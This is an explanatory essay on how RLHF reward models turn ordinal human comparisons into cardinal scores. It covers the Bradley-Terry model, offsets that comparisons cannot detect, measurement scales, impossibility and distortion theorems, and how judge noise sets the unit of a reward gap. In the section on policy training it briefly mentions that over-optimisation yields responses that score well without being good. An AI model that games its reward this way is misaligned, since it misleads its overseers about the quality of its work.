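# Using ordinal preference rewards for decisions that need cardinal magnitudes

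## What does a reward model learn from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments about which of two outputs is better. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good output but struggle to specify one in advance, such as answering a question helpfully or summarising a text faithfully. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) credits it with the success of ChatGPT. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the methods that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Another part, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics, is changing faster.

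People's judgments enter training through the reward model, a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number called the score. Engineers fit the model to comparisons such as "response A is better than response B". These comparisons are ordinal, meaning that they record which response is better but not by how much. The fitting procedure turns them into real-valued scores, which training pipelines treat as cardinal. The sizes of the differences between scores then matter, so one improvement can count twice as much as another.

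### The three steps

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the method its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which used simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair, taking three to five seconds on average. The researchers had practical reasons for collecting ordinal comparisons instead of numerical scores. People found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and comparisons were just as useful for learning what people preferred.

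Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general instructions and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Both teams started with a language model already tuned on examples of good responses. The method then has three steps.

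For InstructGPT, labelers first compared responses to about 33,000 prompts, ranking four to nine responses for each prompt. Each ranking gives one comparison for every pair of responses, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. Labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Engineers then fit the reward model to these comparisons. They take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that returns a single number.

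Last, engineers train the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The policy produces a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. Too much of this training leads to responses that score well without being good, so engineers subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from producing only one kind of answer and keeps its text close to the text used to train the reward model.

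The scores can also be used without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, engineers draw n responses to one prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, they also fine-tune the policy on the responses they keep. Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field.

### From choices to scores

Nearly all of this uses the Bradley–Terry model. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, A has a three in four chance of winning. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, which gave each competitor a "playing strength", and to its formal statement by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952.

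Reward models use the logarithm of the strength as the score. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any real number into a probability. Its input here is the reward gap, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the probability that one will beat the other.

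Running the formula backwards gives the gap that corresponds to any choice rate. The gap equals the natural logarithm of the odds, P / (1 − P):

| Share of judgments for A | Odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.9 |

When agreement is nearly unanimous, small changes in it produce large changes in the reward gap. Raising agreement from 75% to 90% changes fifteen judgments in a hundred and adds 1.1 points to the gap, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% changes nine judgments in a thousand and adds 2.3 points. Large gaps therefore depend on very rare dissenting judgments, which are hard to observe and easy to confuse with misclicks.

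Christiano and colleagues allowed for such slips by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Under that assumption, an observed choice rate of 90% implies a gap of about 2.8, whereas the same choices imply a gap of 2.2 without it. The predicted choice rate also can never pass 95%, so no finite gap fits an observed rate of 99%.

Fitting works by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions match the data. For one comparison, with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

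loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

and training minimises its average over all comparisons. A reward model that gives both responses the same score predicts a coin flip and incurs a loss of 0.69. If it places the chosen response 2.2 points ahead, the loss falls to about 0.11. If it places the chosen response 2.2 points behind, the loss rises to 2.3. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring these losses down, and Lambert notes that practitioners usually pass over the data only once, because reward models overfit quickly.

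### The constant that no comparison can detect

The loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt. Suppose someone takes a fitted reward model and adds a constant c(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, choosing a different constant for each prompt if they like. The new scores are r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), and

r′(x, y_w) − r′(x, y_l) = [r(x, y_w) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_l) + c(x)]

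= r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

Adding a prompt offset c(x) to the reward of every response to a prompt x doesn't change the gap between the rewards of any two responses, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore cannot determine the offset, no matter how many there are or how careful the labelers are.

"The reward" can therefore mean either the score level, which is the number given to a single response, or the reward gap, which is the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a medical question 5.0 and 3.9, and two answers to a request for a poem −2.0 and −3.1. Both gaps are 1.1, so in both cases the model predicts that three in four judgments will favour the first answer. The levels differ by seven points, but the model would fit the comparisons equally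 well if the poems had the higher scores. The loss does not determine the levels, so they presumably come from the network's starting weights and from how it generalises across prompts. This leaves open whether levels are informative when comparing scores across prompts.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this freedom into a training method. They define two reward functions as equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, and show that equivalent functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under reward maximisation with a KL penalty. Because any equivalent function gives the same results, they choose one they can compute from the policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, multiplied by the weight of the KL penalty.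 Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this quantity into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

Teams that keep a separate reward model have to choose a zero point for its scores. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues, noting that the loss is "invariant to shifts in reward", did the same with the labelers' demonstrations. Both methods apply one constant to the whole dataset, so the offsets of individual prompts can still lie anywhere around the zero average.

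*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a finer correction, which subtracts the policy's average score on the same prompt. This removes c(x), but it also removes information about whether the policy's answers to that prompt were good or bad overall, because their average is now always zero.

The same guide warns that raw reward model outputs "can have arbitrary scale and offset". For a model fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss, this is true of the offset but overstated for the scale. Doubling every score turns a gap of 1.1 into 2.2, which raises a prediction of 75% to 90%. The loss penalises that change if 75% was correct. The scale becomes arbitrary later, when engineers rescale the scores for convenience, as Christiano and colleagues did when they normalised their rewards to a constant standard deviation.

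### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Psychologists had the same problem much earlier, when they tried to measure loudness and intelligence. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing any of the information they represent.

An ordinal scale records only order, so its numbers can be changed in any way that preserves the order. First, second and third place in a race could be numbered 1, 5 and 80, and the gap between first and second could be a fraction of a second or a minute. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, has meaningful differences but an arbitrary zero. A rise from 20 to 40 degrees is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and this is still true in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18). But 40 degrees is not twice as hot as 20, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 104 and 68.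 A ratio scale, such as weight, also has a true zero, and only its unit is arbitrary. Four kilograms is twice two kilograms, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

Stevens pointed out that averages of ordinal numbers are wrong to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. He did not want to forbid such averages, because they often led to useful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions drawn from them. The same applies to averages of reward scores.

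Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, add the absolute scale, which leaves no choice in how to assign the numbers. Their example is counting the people in a room. They also classify cardinal utility, the economist's measure of how much a person values something, as an interval scale.

Bradley-Terry scores do not fit neatly into any of these classes. Within one prompt, the zero is arbitrary, as with Celsius, but the unit is fixed because each additional point multiplies a response's odds of being preferred by e, or about 2.7. The unit is the same across prompts, but each prompt has its own unknown zero. Scores are measured in log-odds, and treating them as measurements of quality requires a further argument about when score gaps track strength of preference.

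### Where the sizes come from

A single label is ordinal by Stevens's test because it doesn't change under any transformation of the scores that preserves their order. If three responses to one prompt have scores of 0, 1 and 2, cubing them gives 0, 1 and 8, and every "A is better than B" stays true. But the Bradley-Terry probability that the top response beats the middle one rises from 73% to 99.9%. The gaps between fitted scores therefore contain information that no individual label does.

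The size of the gap between two rewards depends partly on how often people prefer one response to the other. Suppose a hundred people compare A with B and ninety choose A. Each label gives only an order, but because the labels conflict, the average loss is lowest at a finite gap of 2.2, where the predicted probability that A is chosen matches the observed 90%. If all hundred choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The same happens when a pair has only one label, which is common. The gap then stays finite only because the network has to fit many similar pairs with the same weights and because training stops. A gap in a real reward model is therefore mostly an inference from how people judged other, similar responses.

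The rest comes from the model's assumptions. The sigmoid is one of several curves that statisticians use for comparisons. Fang and colleagues list alternatives such as the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes bell-shaped noise. A different curve assigns different score gaps to the same choice rates. The model also assumes that one score per response can explain the choice rates for every pair. Nine responses to one prompt have 36 pairwise choice rates, and Bradley-Terry fits them with only eight free numbers. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits, but training still produces scores.

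Reinforcement learning then uses these numbers as cardinal rewards. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the log-odds that a summary is the better one, and used that output directly as the reward. The algorithm maximises the average reward, so one response that scores four points above the alternative offsets two that each score two points below. But the reward model learned to assign those points only from which response won each comparison.

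## Which decisions need more than a ranking?

How much the missing sizes matter depends on what engineers do with the scores. Picking the best of several answers to one question takes only their order. Most other uses take more:

| Decision | What the scores must carry |
|---|---|
| Keep the best of n responses to one prompt | The order of those responses |
| Accept a worse answer to one prompt in return for a better answer to another | A common unit across prompts |
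| Add scores for several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness | A common unit across objectives |
| Apply one cutoff, say 2 points, to every prompt | A common unit and a common zero |
| Choose between a safe response and one that may turn out very well or very badly | Gap ratios that reflect attitudes to risk |

A common unit means that a gap of one point is the same improvement wherever it occurs. The cutoff is the only decision in the table that depends on score levels. In the earlier example, a cutoff at 2 passes both medical answers and rejects both poems. A prompt offset of seven points would make the poems pass too, and no comparison can detect that offset.

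In the choice under risk, three outcomes might score 0, 1 and 2. A gamble with an even chance of the best and worst outcomes then averages 1, the same as getting the middle outcome for certain. Cubing the scores keeps their order but raises the gamble's average to 4, while the middle outcome still scores 1.

### When order is enough

The case for settling for order comes from Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. A reward model exists to find good responses, they argue, so it only has to put responses in the right order. They call this order consistency. Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one. For any two prompt-response pairs, the condition is

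(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) · (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0.

The product is positive when both differences have the same sign. A learned reward that meets the condition everywhere is a strictly increasing function of the true reward, so both are highest at the same response. Best-of-n returns the same answer whether the scores are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 8. The condition only has to hold between responses to the same prompt, because best-of-n never compares responses to different prompts.

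The Bradley-Terry loss trains a model to predict how often people will choose each response, which is harder than ranking the responses. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the conference version of the paper, cites neural classifiers as a precedent. Engineers use them for their accuracy even though their probabilities are overconfident.

Sun and colleagues tried a simpler method on this basis. They labeled one response in each comparison a winner and the other a loser, trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label from a single response, and used the classifier's log-odds as the score. They compared it with Bradley-Terry models across more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of helpful and harmless dialogue. In each run, they used the reward model to pick the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally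 picked better responses, and their performance fell less when labels were noisy, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

These results support the argument when best-of-n is used with simulated annotators. The labels came from existing reward models with added noise, so a true score was guaranteed to exist. The team did not test reinforcement learning, which would have needed a separate training run for each setup.

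Sun and colleagues also write that a monotonic transformation of the reward "won't affect optimization results". This holds for picking the option with the highest reward, but not for maximising a total or an average. Suppose a model can give the better answer to only one of two prompts, a medical question and a request for a poem. The worse and better medical answers have rewards of 0 and 3, and the worse and better poems have rewards of 10 and 12. Choosing the better medical answer gives a total of 3 + 10 = 13, and choosing the better poem gives 0 + 12 = 12. Squaring the four rewards gives 0, 9, 100 and 144. This preserves their order, even across the two prompts, but the totals become 109 and 144, so choosing the better poem now gives the higher total.

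This example also limits what another of their proposals can achieve. Order consistency doesn't require both responses in a comparison to answer the same prompt, so they suggest having annotators compare responses to different prompts. They reason that people label a pair correctly more often when the responses differ more in quality. They model an annotator's chance of being right as sigmoid(β · |gap|), where gap is the difference in quality and β measures the annotator's skill. If responses to one prompt have normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly when β²σ² = 1 and about 84% when it is 10. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, because the typical quality of answers varies from prompt to prompt.

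They prove that comparing responses across prompts never lowers the expected share of correct labels if response quality follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution with the same shape for every prompt, and if labeling accuracy rises with the quality gap at a diminishing rate. In the experiments, cross-prompt labels produced better reward models than the same number of same-prompt labels. The advantage was largest when the two responses to a prompt were close in quality, and it mostly vanished when the researchers paired the best of ten responses with the worst. Randomly drawn pairs, which annotators usually get, resembled the close pairs.

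I would expect human annotators to find this harder, but the experiments cannot settle it.

The simulated annotators were reward models that scored every response on one scale, so comparing a poem with a medical answer was no harder for them than comparing two poems. People would first have to decide what such a comparison means. Even a perfect ranking across prompts would not settle the choice between the better medical answer and the better poem, as the squared scores show.

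### Two models and two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, turn this kind of example into an impossibility theorem. They consider a single developer with preferences over whole models, so the result doesn't depend on disagreement among people. Each entry in the developer's dataset records a prompt, two responses and which response the developer prefers. The feasible set is the set of models that training could reach. They prove that no algorithm working from such a dataset, however large, can pick the developer's favourite feasible model for all possible preferences and feasible sets.

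The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model M gives the better answer to a medical question, and model P writes the better poem. They are otherwise identical, and no other model is feasible. To put numbers on the construction, let a clinic and a poetry magazine each choose between them:

| | Gap on the medical question | Gap on the poem | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 5 in favour of M | 1 in favour of P | M |
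| Magazine | 1 in favour of M | 5 in favour of P | P |

The clinic and the magazine agree about which response to each prompt is better, so they produce identical datasets. An algorithm given the same data and the same feasible set must return the same model to both. If it returns M, the magazine gets the wrong model, and if it returns P, the clinic does. More labels of the same kind would not help, because the two would agree on those as well. Choosing between M and P at random would give at least one of them the wrong model at least half the time.

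The same construction works for objectives. Two developers can agree on which response is more helpful and which is more harmless, and still disagree about whether helpfulness or harmlessness matters more.

Whether rankings are enough depends largely on which models training can reach. If training could reach a model with M's medical answer and P's poem, both developers would want it, and rankings would be enough to find it. The theorem matters in practice only if improving the model on one prompt makes it worse on another. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs by following 100 validation examples through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than at the start. Trade-offs would produce this pattern, but validation loss can also rise because a label is wrong or the model generalises badly.

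The theorem also assumes that the labels contain no informative noise. If choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, the clinic would pick M's medical answer 99% of the time and the magazine 73% of the time, so with enough labels their datasets would differ. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that choice rates measure importance. Fixing an obvious spelling mistake and fixing dangerous medical advice could both win nearly every comparison. This objection is about how people choose, and the proof does not establish it.

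### What would be enough

Whitfill and Slocum also work out which scores would settle the choice between models. They assume that the developer's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: the developer can compare any two models.
- Transitivity: preferring M to N and N to P implies preferring M to P.
- Continuity: if N ranks between M and P, some mixtures of M and P are worth exactly as much as N.
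- Independence: mixing both models in a comparison with the same third model, in the same proportion, does not change which one the developer prefers.

The conditions hold exactly when there are scores r such that the developer always prefers the model π with the higher total

U(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y | x) · r(x, y).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The result comes from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. A prompt corresponds to a state of the world, a response to an outcome, and a model to a bet that fixes the probability of each outcome in each state.

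The uniqueness theorem then states how much freedom is left in the scores. Two sets of scores r and r′ represent the same preferences over models if and only if

r′(x, y) = a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The offset b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, but it adds the same amount to every model's total because each model's probabilities for a prompt sum to one. The offset is undetectable in a Bradley-Terry reward model, and it makes a fixed cutoff unreliable, but it doesn't affect comparisons between the models' totals.

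The multiplier a, by contrast, has to be the same for every prompt. Multiplying only the poem scores by ten would give the clinic a gap of 10 on the poem against 5 on the medical question, and the clinic would appear to prefer P. Rankings stay the same even if the scores on each prompt go through a different increasing transformation. Asking the developer to choose between gambles over responses would narrow the set of possible transformations, but if each gamble concerned only one prompt, every prompt would still have its own multiplier.

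The total has no separate weight for how often users send each prompt, so r has to reflect frequency as well as importance. Independence also rules out some plausible preferences. For example, a developer might want the model to give two users the same answer to a political question, without minding which answer. The value of one response then depends on the other, which no sum of separate scores can represent. Scores with a common unit are therefore enough for developers who value prompts separately, but not for this developer.

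### How much can a ranking lose?

The clinic and magazine examples show that an algorithm can choose wrongly, but not how much worse the wrong choice can be. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give a lower bound on the worst-case loss. They treat a pretrained model as a fixed set of strategies for answering prompts. Post-training changes only which strategy the model uses for each prompt. Prompts that the model can't distinguish have to share a strategy, or a random mixture of strategies.

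In their opening example, three prompts look identical to the model and it has three strategies. These utilities fit the example:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Strategy B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C has the highest total but is not the best strategy for any single prompt. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier proof that standard RLHF is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every option ranked below it. A gets 4 points, C gets 3 and B gets 2, so the rule selects A. A different voting rule would not solve the problem. If C were worth 0.4 on the first two prompts, every ranking would stay the same, but C's total would drop to 1.3 and A would be the right choice.

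Zhao and colleagues think that backtracking, in which a model stops to check or revise its reasoning, is a strategy like C. It helps when the model has made a mistake and wastes time when it hasn't. They tested half of this idea by asking whether a judge marks backtracking down when the answer is right anyway. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer 50 questions from each of the MATH and LiveBench benchmarks, ten times per question. They paired a correct answer that included backtracking with one that did not, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeler, chose between them.

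With instructions modelled on those for InstructGPT, the judge preferred the direct answer in 78% of MATH pairs and 52% of LiveBench pairs, and the backtracking answer in 22% and 41%. With a terse request to pick the better response, it chose the direct answer in 94% and 70%. The direct answers were also shorter, so a second comparison used the shortest answer of each kind. The judge still preferred the direct answer, in 72% of MATH pairs and 56% of LiveBench pairs with the full instructions, and in 78% and 70% with the terse ones.

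The MATH result is clear for this judge, but the 56% on LiveBench is not, because with at most 50 pairs the standard error is about seven points. The test also leaves out the cases where backtracking is most useful, because both answers in every pair were correct. If the direct answer were wrong and the backtracking answer correct, a labeler would presumably choose the correct one. No humans judged the pairs, and nobody trained a model on the judgments. So the experiment shows how comparisons could penalise a useful habit, but not that backtracking has the higher total utility or that RLHF removes it.

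### The worst case

For the general result, Zhao and colleagues use distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. The measure comes from the study of elections, and *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) traces it to work by Procaccia and Rosenschein in 2006. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average utility, while one with a distortion of 5 achieves only a fifth of it in the worst case.

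The theorem shows that for any pretrained model and any training method that learns only from comparisons, some utilities make the distortion at least proportional to the square root of the number of strategies. This lower bound holds even if the comparisons are unlimited and noise-free and the method can request new ones during training. It also holds when people don't disagree, whereas the distortion in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) comes from disagreement.

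The proof works by choosing the utilities after the method has committed itself. Call the number of strategies m:

1. Split the prompts into k groups, mixed so evenly that every set of prompts the model treats alike contains about the same share of each group.
2. Let the prompts in each group rank a different strategy first, and let them rank the remaining strategies in a fixed order.
3. Give these rankings to the training method, which returns a model. For each set of prompts it treats alike, the model must use at least one of the k favourites with probability 1/k or less.
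4. On prompts that rank this neglected strategy first, make it worth nearly 1 and everything else worth nearly nothing. On all other prompts, make every strategy worth about 1/m. Both choices fit the rankings.

With 100 strategies and ten groups, the right strategy would raise utility a lot on a tenth of the prompts, but the trained model uses it on those prompts at most a tenth of the time. The model's average utility is about 0.02. A model that always used the neglected strategy would average about 0.11, more than five times as much.

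The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't predict how much a real training run will lose. Its worst case uses utilities chosen to defeat the method, and human values may not fit that pattern. Nobody knows how to count the strategies in a language model, and the theorem doesn't specify the constant in front of the square root. It also requires far more prompts than strategies or internal categories of prompt, and the bound weakens as the model distinguishes prompts more finely.

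### Can noisy choices supply the sizes?

Real labels are noisy, and under the usual Bradley-Terry model we can infer utility gaps in a common unit from the noise. Zhao and colleagues show how much this depends on the exact form of the model. In what they call a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores, the utility u is the strength in the Bradley-Terry formula, rather than its logarithm. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a choice rate of 90%, as do 0.0009 and 0.0001. A fitted reward model would learn the logarithm of u, so adding an undetectable constant to its scores would multiply the utilities. The constant that was harmless in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem therefore becomes an unknown unit for each prompt.

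Under this model, the lower bound on distortion grows with the number of strategies rather than with its square root. This difference does not show that noise increases distortion, because the square-root bound holds even when the utilities for each prompt sum to one, whereas this theorem lets some prompts matter far more than others.

Choice rates alone may not reveal which curve relates them to scores. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives an example with three outcomes. The best beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. The sigmoid fits these rates with scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A curve made of straight segments fits them equally well with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The right choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of the best and a 39% chance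 of the worst depends on the curve. The middle outcome scores 0 under both curves, but the gamble averages −0.024 under the sigmoid and +0.005 under the other curve. (The printed proof swaps the two probabilities, which makes the certain outcome better under both curves.) The paper's positive results therefore require knowing the curve in advance.

### Adding a few questions about size

Zhao and colleagues see more promise in asking directly about magnitudes, and draw on a result from Amanatidis and colleagues. In an election with m candidates, a deterministic rule that sees only rankings can have a distortion proportional to m². Asking each voter for the value of one candidate reduces the distortion to one proportional to m. Asking each voter a number of questions proportional to (log m)² reduces it to a constant.

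The method uses binary search on each voter's ranking to find the lowest-ranked candidate worth at least a given fraction of the favourite. It treats every candidate ranked between the favourite and that one as worth the same as that one. Repeating the search with smaller fractions gives a rough value for each candidate, and the candidate with the highest total across voters wins. The guarantee still holds if voters' answers are only accurate to within a constant factor. A version with yes-or-no questions, such as "is this at least three times as good as that?", also works if each voter's values sum to one.

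Zhao and colleagues call this "a minimal amount of cardinal data", but the count is per voter, and prompts are the voters in their analogy. With m = 1,000 strategies, (log₂ m)² is about 100 questions for every prompt, ignoring any constant factor. That is a tenth as many as valuing every strategy would take, but far more than the single comparison that many response pairs get now. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), a survey, reports a conjecture that a number proportional to log m would be enough, or about ten questions per prompt. The original proof concerns an election with one winner, which corresponds to a model that uses the same strategy for every prompt. Zhao and colleagues apply it, without a separate proof, to models that use different strategies for different prompts.

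## When does a reward gap measure strength of preference?

The clinic and the magazine produced identical datasets because neither ever made a mistake. The best case for reading reward gaps as sizes starts from the mistakes that real judges make. Suppose one person compares the same two essays many times. If one essay is far better, the person picks it nearly every time. If the essays are close, mood and attention sometimes tip the choice the other way. How often the person picks each essay then indicates how far apart the essays are, even though each choice gives only an order.

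### From errors to distances

The idea goes back to Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. Fechner measured the smallest differences that people could detect, called just noticeable differences. Dzhafarov and Colonius point out that these mattered to him mainly as the basis for a mathematical theory of subjective differences. If all just noticeable differences are equal steps, the number of steps between two sensations measures the distance between them.

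The psychologist Louis Thurstone extended the method to qualities with no physical measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone supposed that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. The law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂).

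S₁ and S₂ are the typical excellence of the two specimens, σ₁ and σ₂ are the sizes of their fluctuations, and r is the correlation between the fluctuations. x₁₂ is the choice rate converted to a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A choice rate of 84% gives x₁₂ = 1, which puts the specimens 1.41σ apart if their fluctuations are independent and both of size σ. The Bradley-Terry model works the same way with a slightly different curve.

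The philosopher Donald Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak showed that the argument can do without any particular curve. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) write P(a, b) for the probability that a person chooses a over b, and call u a utility function if

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d).

Choice rates then put utility differences in order. Their sizes can be measured with a series of essays in which each essay beats the one before it 60% of the time. Each step is the same utility difference, so an essay four steps up is twice as far away in utility as an essay two steps up. The choice rates between essays two, three and four steps apart trace out the error curve, so the curve need not be assumed.

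Gerard Debreu gave conditions under which this works in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). As Davidson and Marschak report them, they are:

- Whenever P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), also P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).
- If b beats a at least as often as some rate q, and c beats a at most that often, some option d beats a at exactly the rate q.
- P(x, z) depends continuously on P(x, y) and P(y, z).

Under these conditions, choice rates alone determine a utility function up to an arbitrary zero and unit, which makes it an interval scale. The conditions can be tested against data. For example, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, the conditions require A to beat C at least 80% of the time.

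I think this argument shows that choice rates can in principle carry cardinal information. But it applies when one judge compares finely graded options many times, whereas reward models usually learn from a few responses per prompt and one label per pair.

### What another error curve would give

Without a ladder of responses, engineers have to assume a curve that converts choice rates into reward gaps. The table applies three such curves to the same choice rates, each scaled so that a 75% choice rate gives a gap of 1. The Cauchy curve describes a judge who is usually accurate but occasionally makes very large errors.

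| Choice rate | Sigmoid | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 31.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 | 318.3 |

The sigmoid and the normal curve give nearly the same reward gap for preference probabilities up to 90%, so the choice between them hardly matters for close comparisons. At 99.9%, the sigmoid gives a gap over a third larger than the normal curve does, and the Cauchy curve gives one about fifty times the sigmoid's.

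Thurstone treated the normal curve as part of the definition of the scale, which he called "at best an artificial construct". He also proposed testing a curve by checking whether the distances stay consistent when other specimens are used to define them, and he expected only one form of curve to pass. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. If we add the two gaps, the sigmoid predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time, the normal curve 99.5%, and the Cauchy curve 94.9%. A few hundred judgments of A against C would be enough to rule out the Cauchy curve if it were wrong. Telling the sigmoid from the normal curve would take far more, since they predict 12 and 5 wins for C per thousand judgments.

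### The judge's noise sets the unit

Even with the right curve, a choice rate depends on the judge as well as on the responses. If the true difference in utility is d and the judge's noise has size s, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(d / s),

and the fitted gap is d / s. Take a pair with d = 1. A hurried judge with s = 1 picks the better response 73% of the time, which gives a gap of 1. A careful judge with s = 1/3 picks it 95% of the time, which gives a gap of 3. The two judges may value the improvement equally, but the careful judge's gap is three times as large.

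Noise in each judge's choices makes reward gaps hard to compare when it varies by topic. If it were the same everywhere, it would multiply every gap by the same number and do no harm. But if doctors label medical answers carefully and contractors label poems in a hurry, a one-point gap on a poem represents a larger improvement than a one-point gap on a medical answer. The scores then lack a common unit of improvement, even though each point still multiplies the odds of being preferred by e.

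The amount of noise can also depend on the responses being compared. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone (1927) showed that a common assumption of the time, that differences people notice equally often are equal, holds only when the specimens are equally ambiguous. In his example, judges' impressions of the excellence of handwriting specimens A, B and C fluctuate by 1, 1.5 and 2.25 units respectively. B is 1 unit better than A, and C is 1.5 units better than B. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment gives a choice rate of 71% for both pairs, although the second difference is 50% larger.

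Thurstone thought equal ambiguity was a safe assumption for lifted weights, which look alike, but unlikely to hold for English compositions. Responses from a language model are much more like compositions than weights. A factual correction may look equally good on every reading, while a metaphor's appeal varies with the reader's mood. The metaphor would then get a smaller reward gap than the correction for the same improvement in quality.

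Repeated judgments are also harder to collect for text. A person can lift the same cylinder several hundred times and judge it afresh, but someone who has found a mistake in an answer will remember it. Teams therefore tend to pool labels from many people. Thurstone regarded pooling as a further assumption, safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way", because dissent in a split group may come from lasting disagreement between people rather than from errors.

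### A misspelling and a dangerous dose

Thurstone's objection concerns differences in perceived quality. A difference can also be easy to notice without being important, which was Whitfill and Slocum's point about spelling mistakes and dangerous medical advice. Suppose 99 of 100 judgments favour a correct answer over the same answer with an obvious misspelling, and 99 of another 100 favour a correct answer about a drug over one that recommends a dangerous dose. Both reward gaps are 4.6, although most people would accept many misspellings to prevent one poisoning.

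Even if the identification argument is correct, a judge who cares much more about the dose would plausibly make fewer errors on it when errors come from weighing the answers. But when one answer is obviously worse, the remaining errors may be misclicks and lapses of attention, which need not depend on the stakes. If labelers answer at random 2% of the time, they will pick the worse response in 1% of judgments on every obvious pair, and the gap of 4.6 will measure the rate of lapses.

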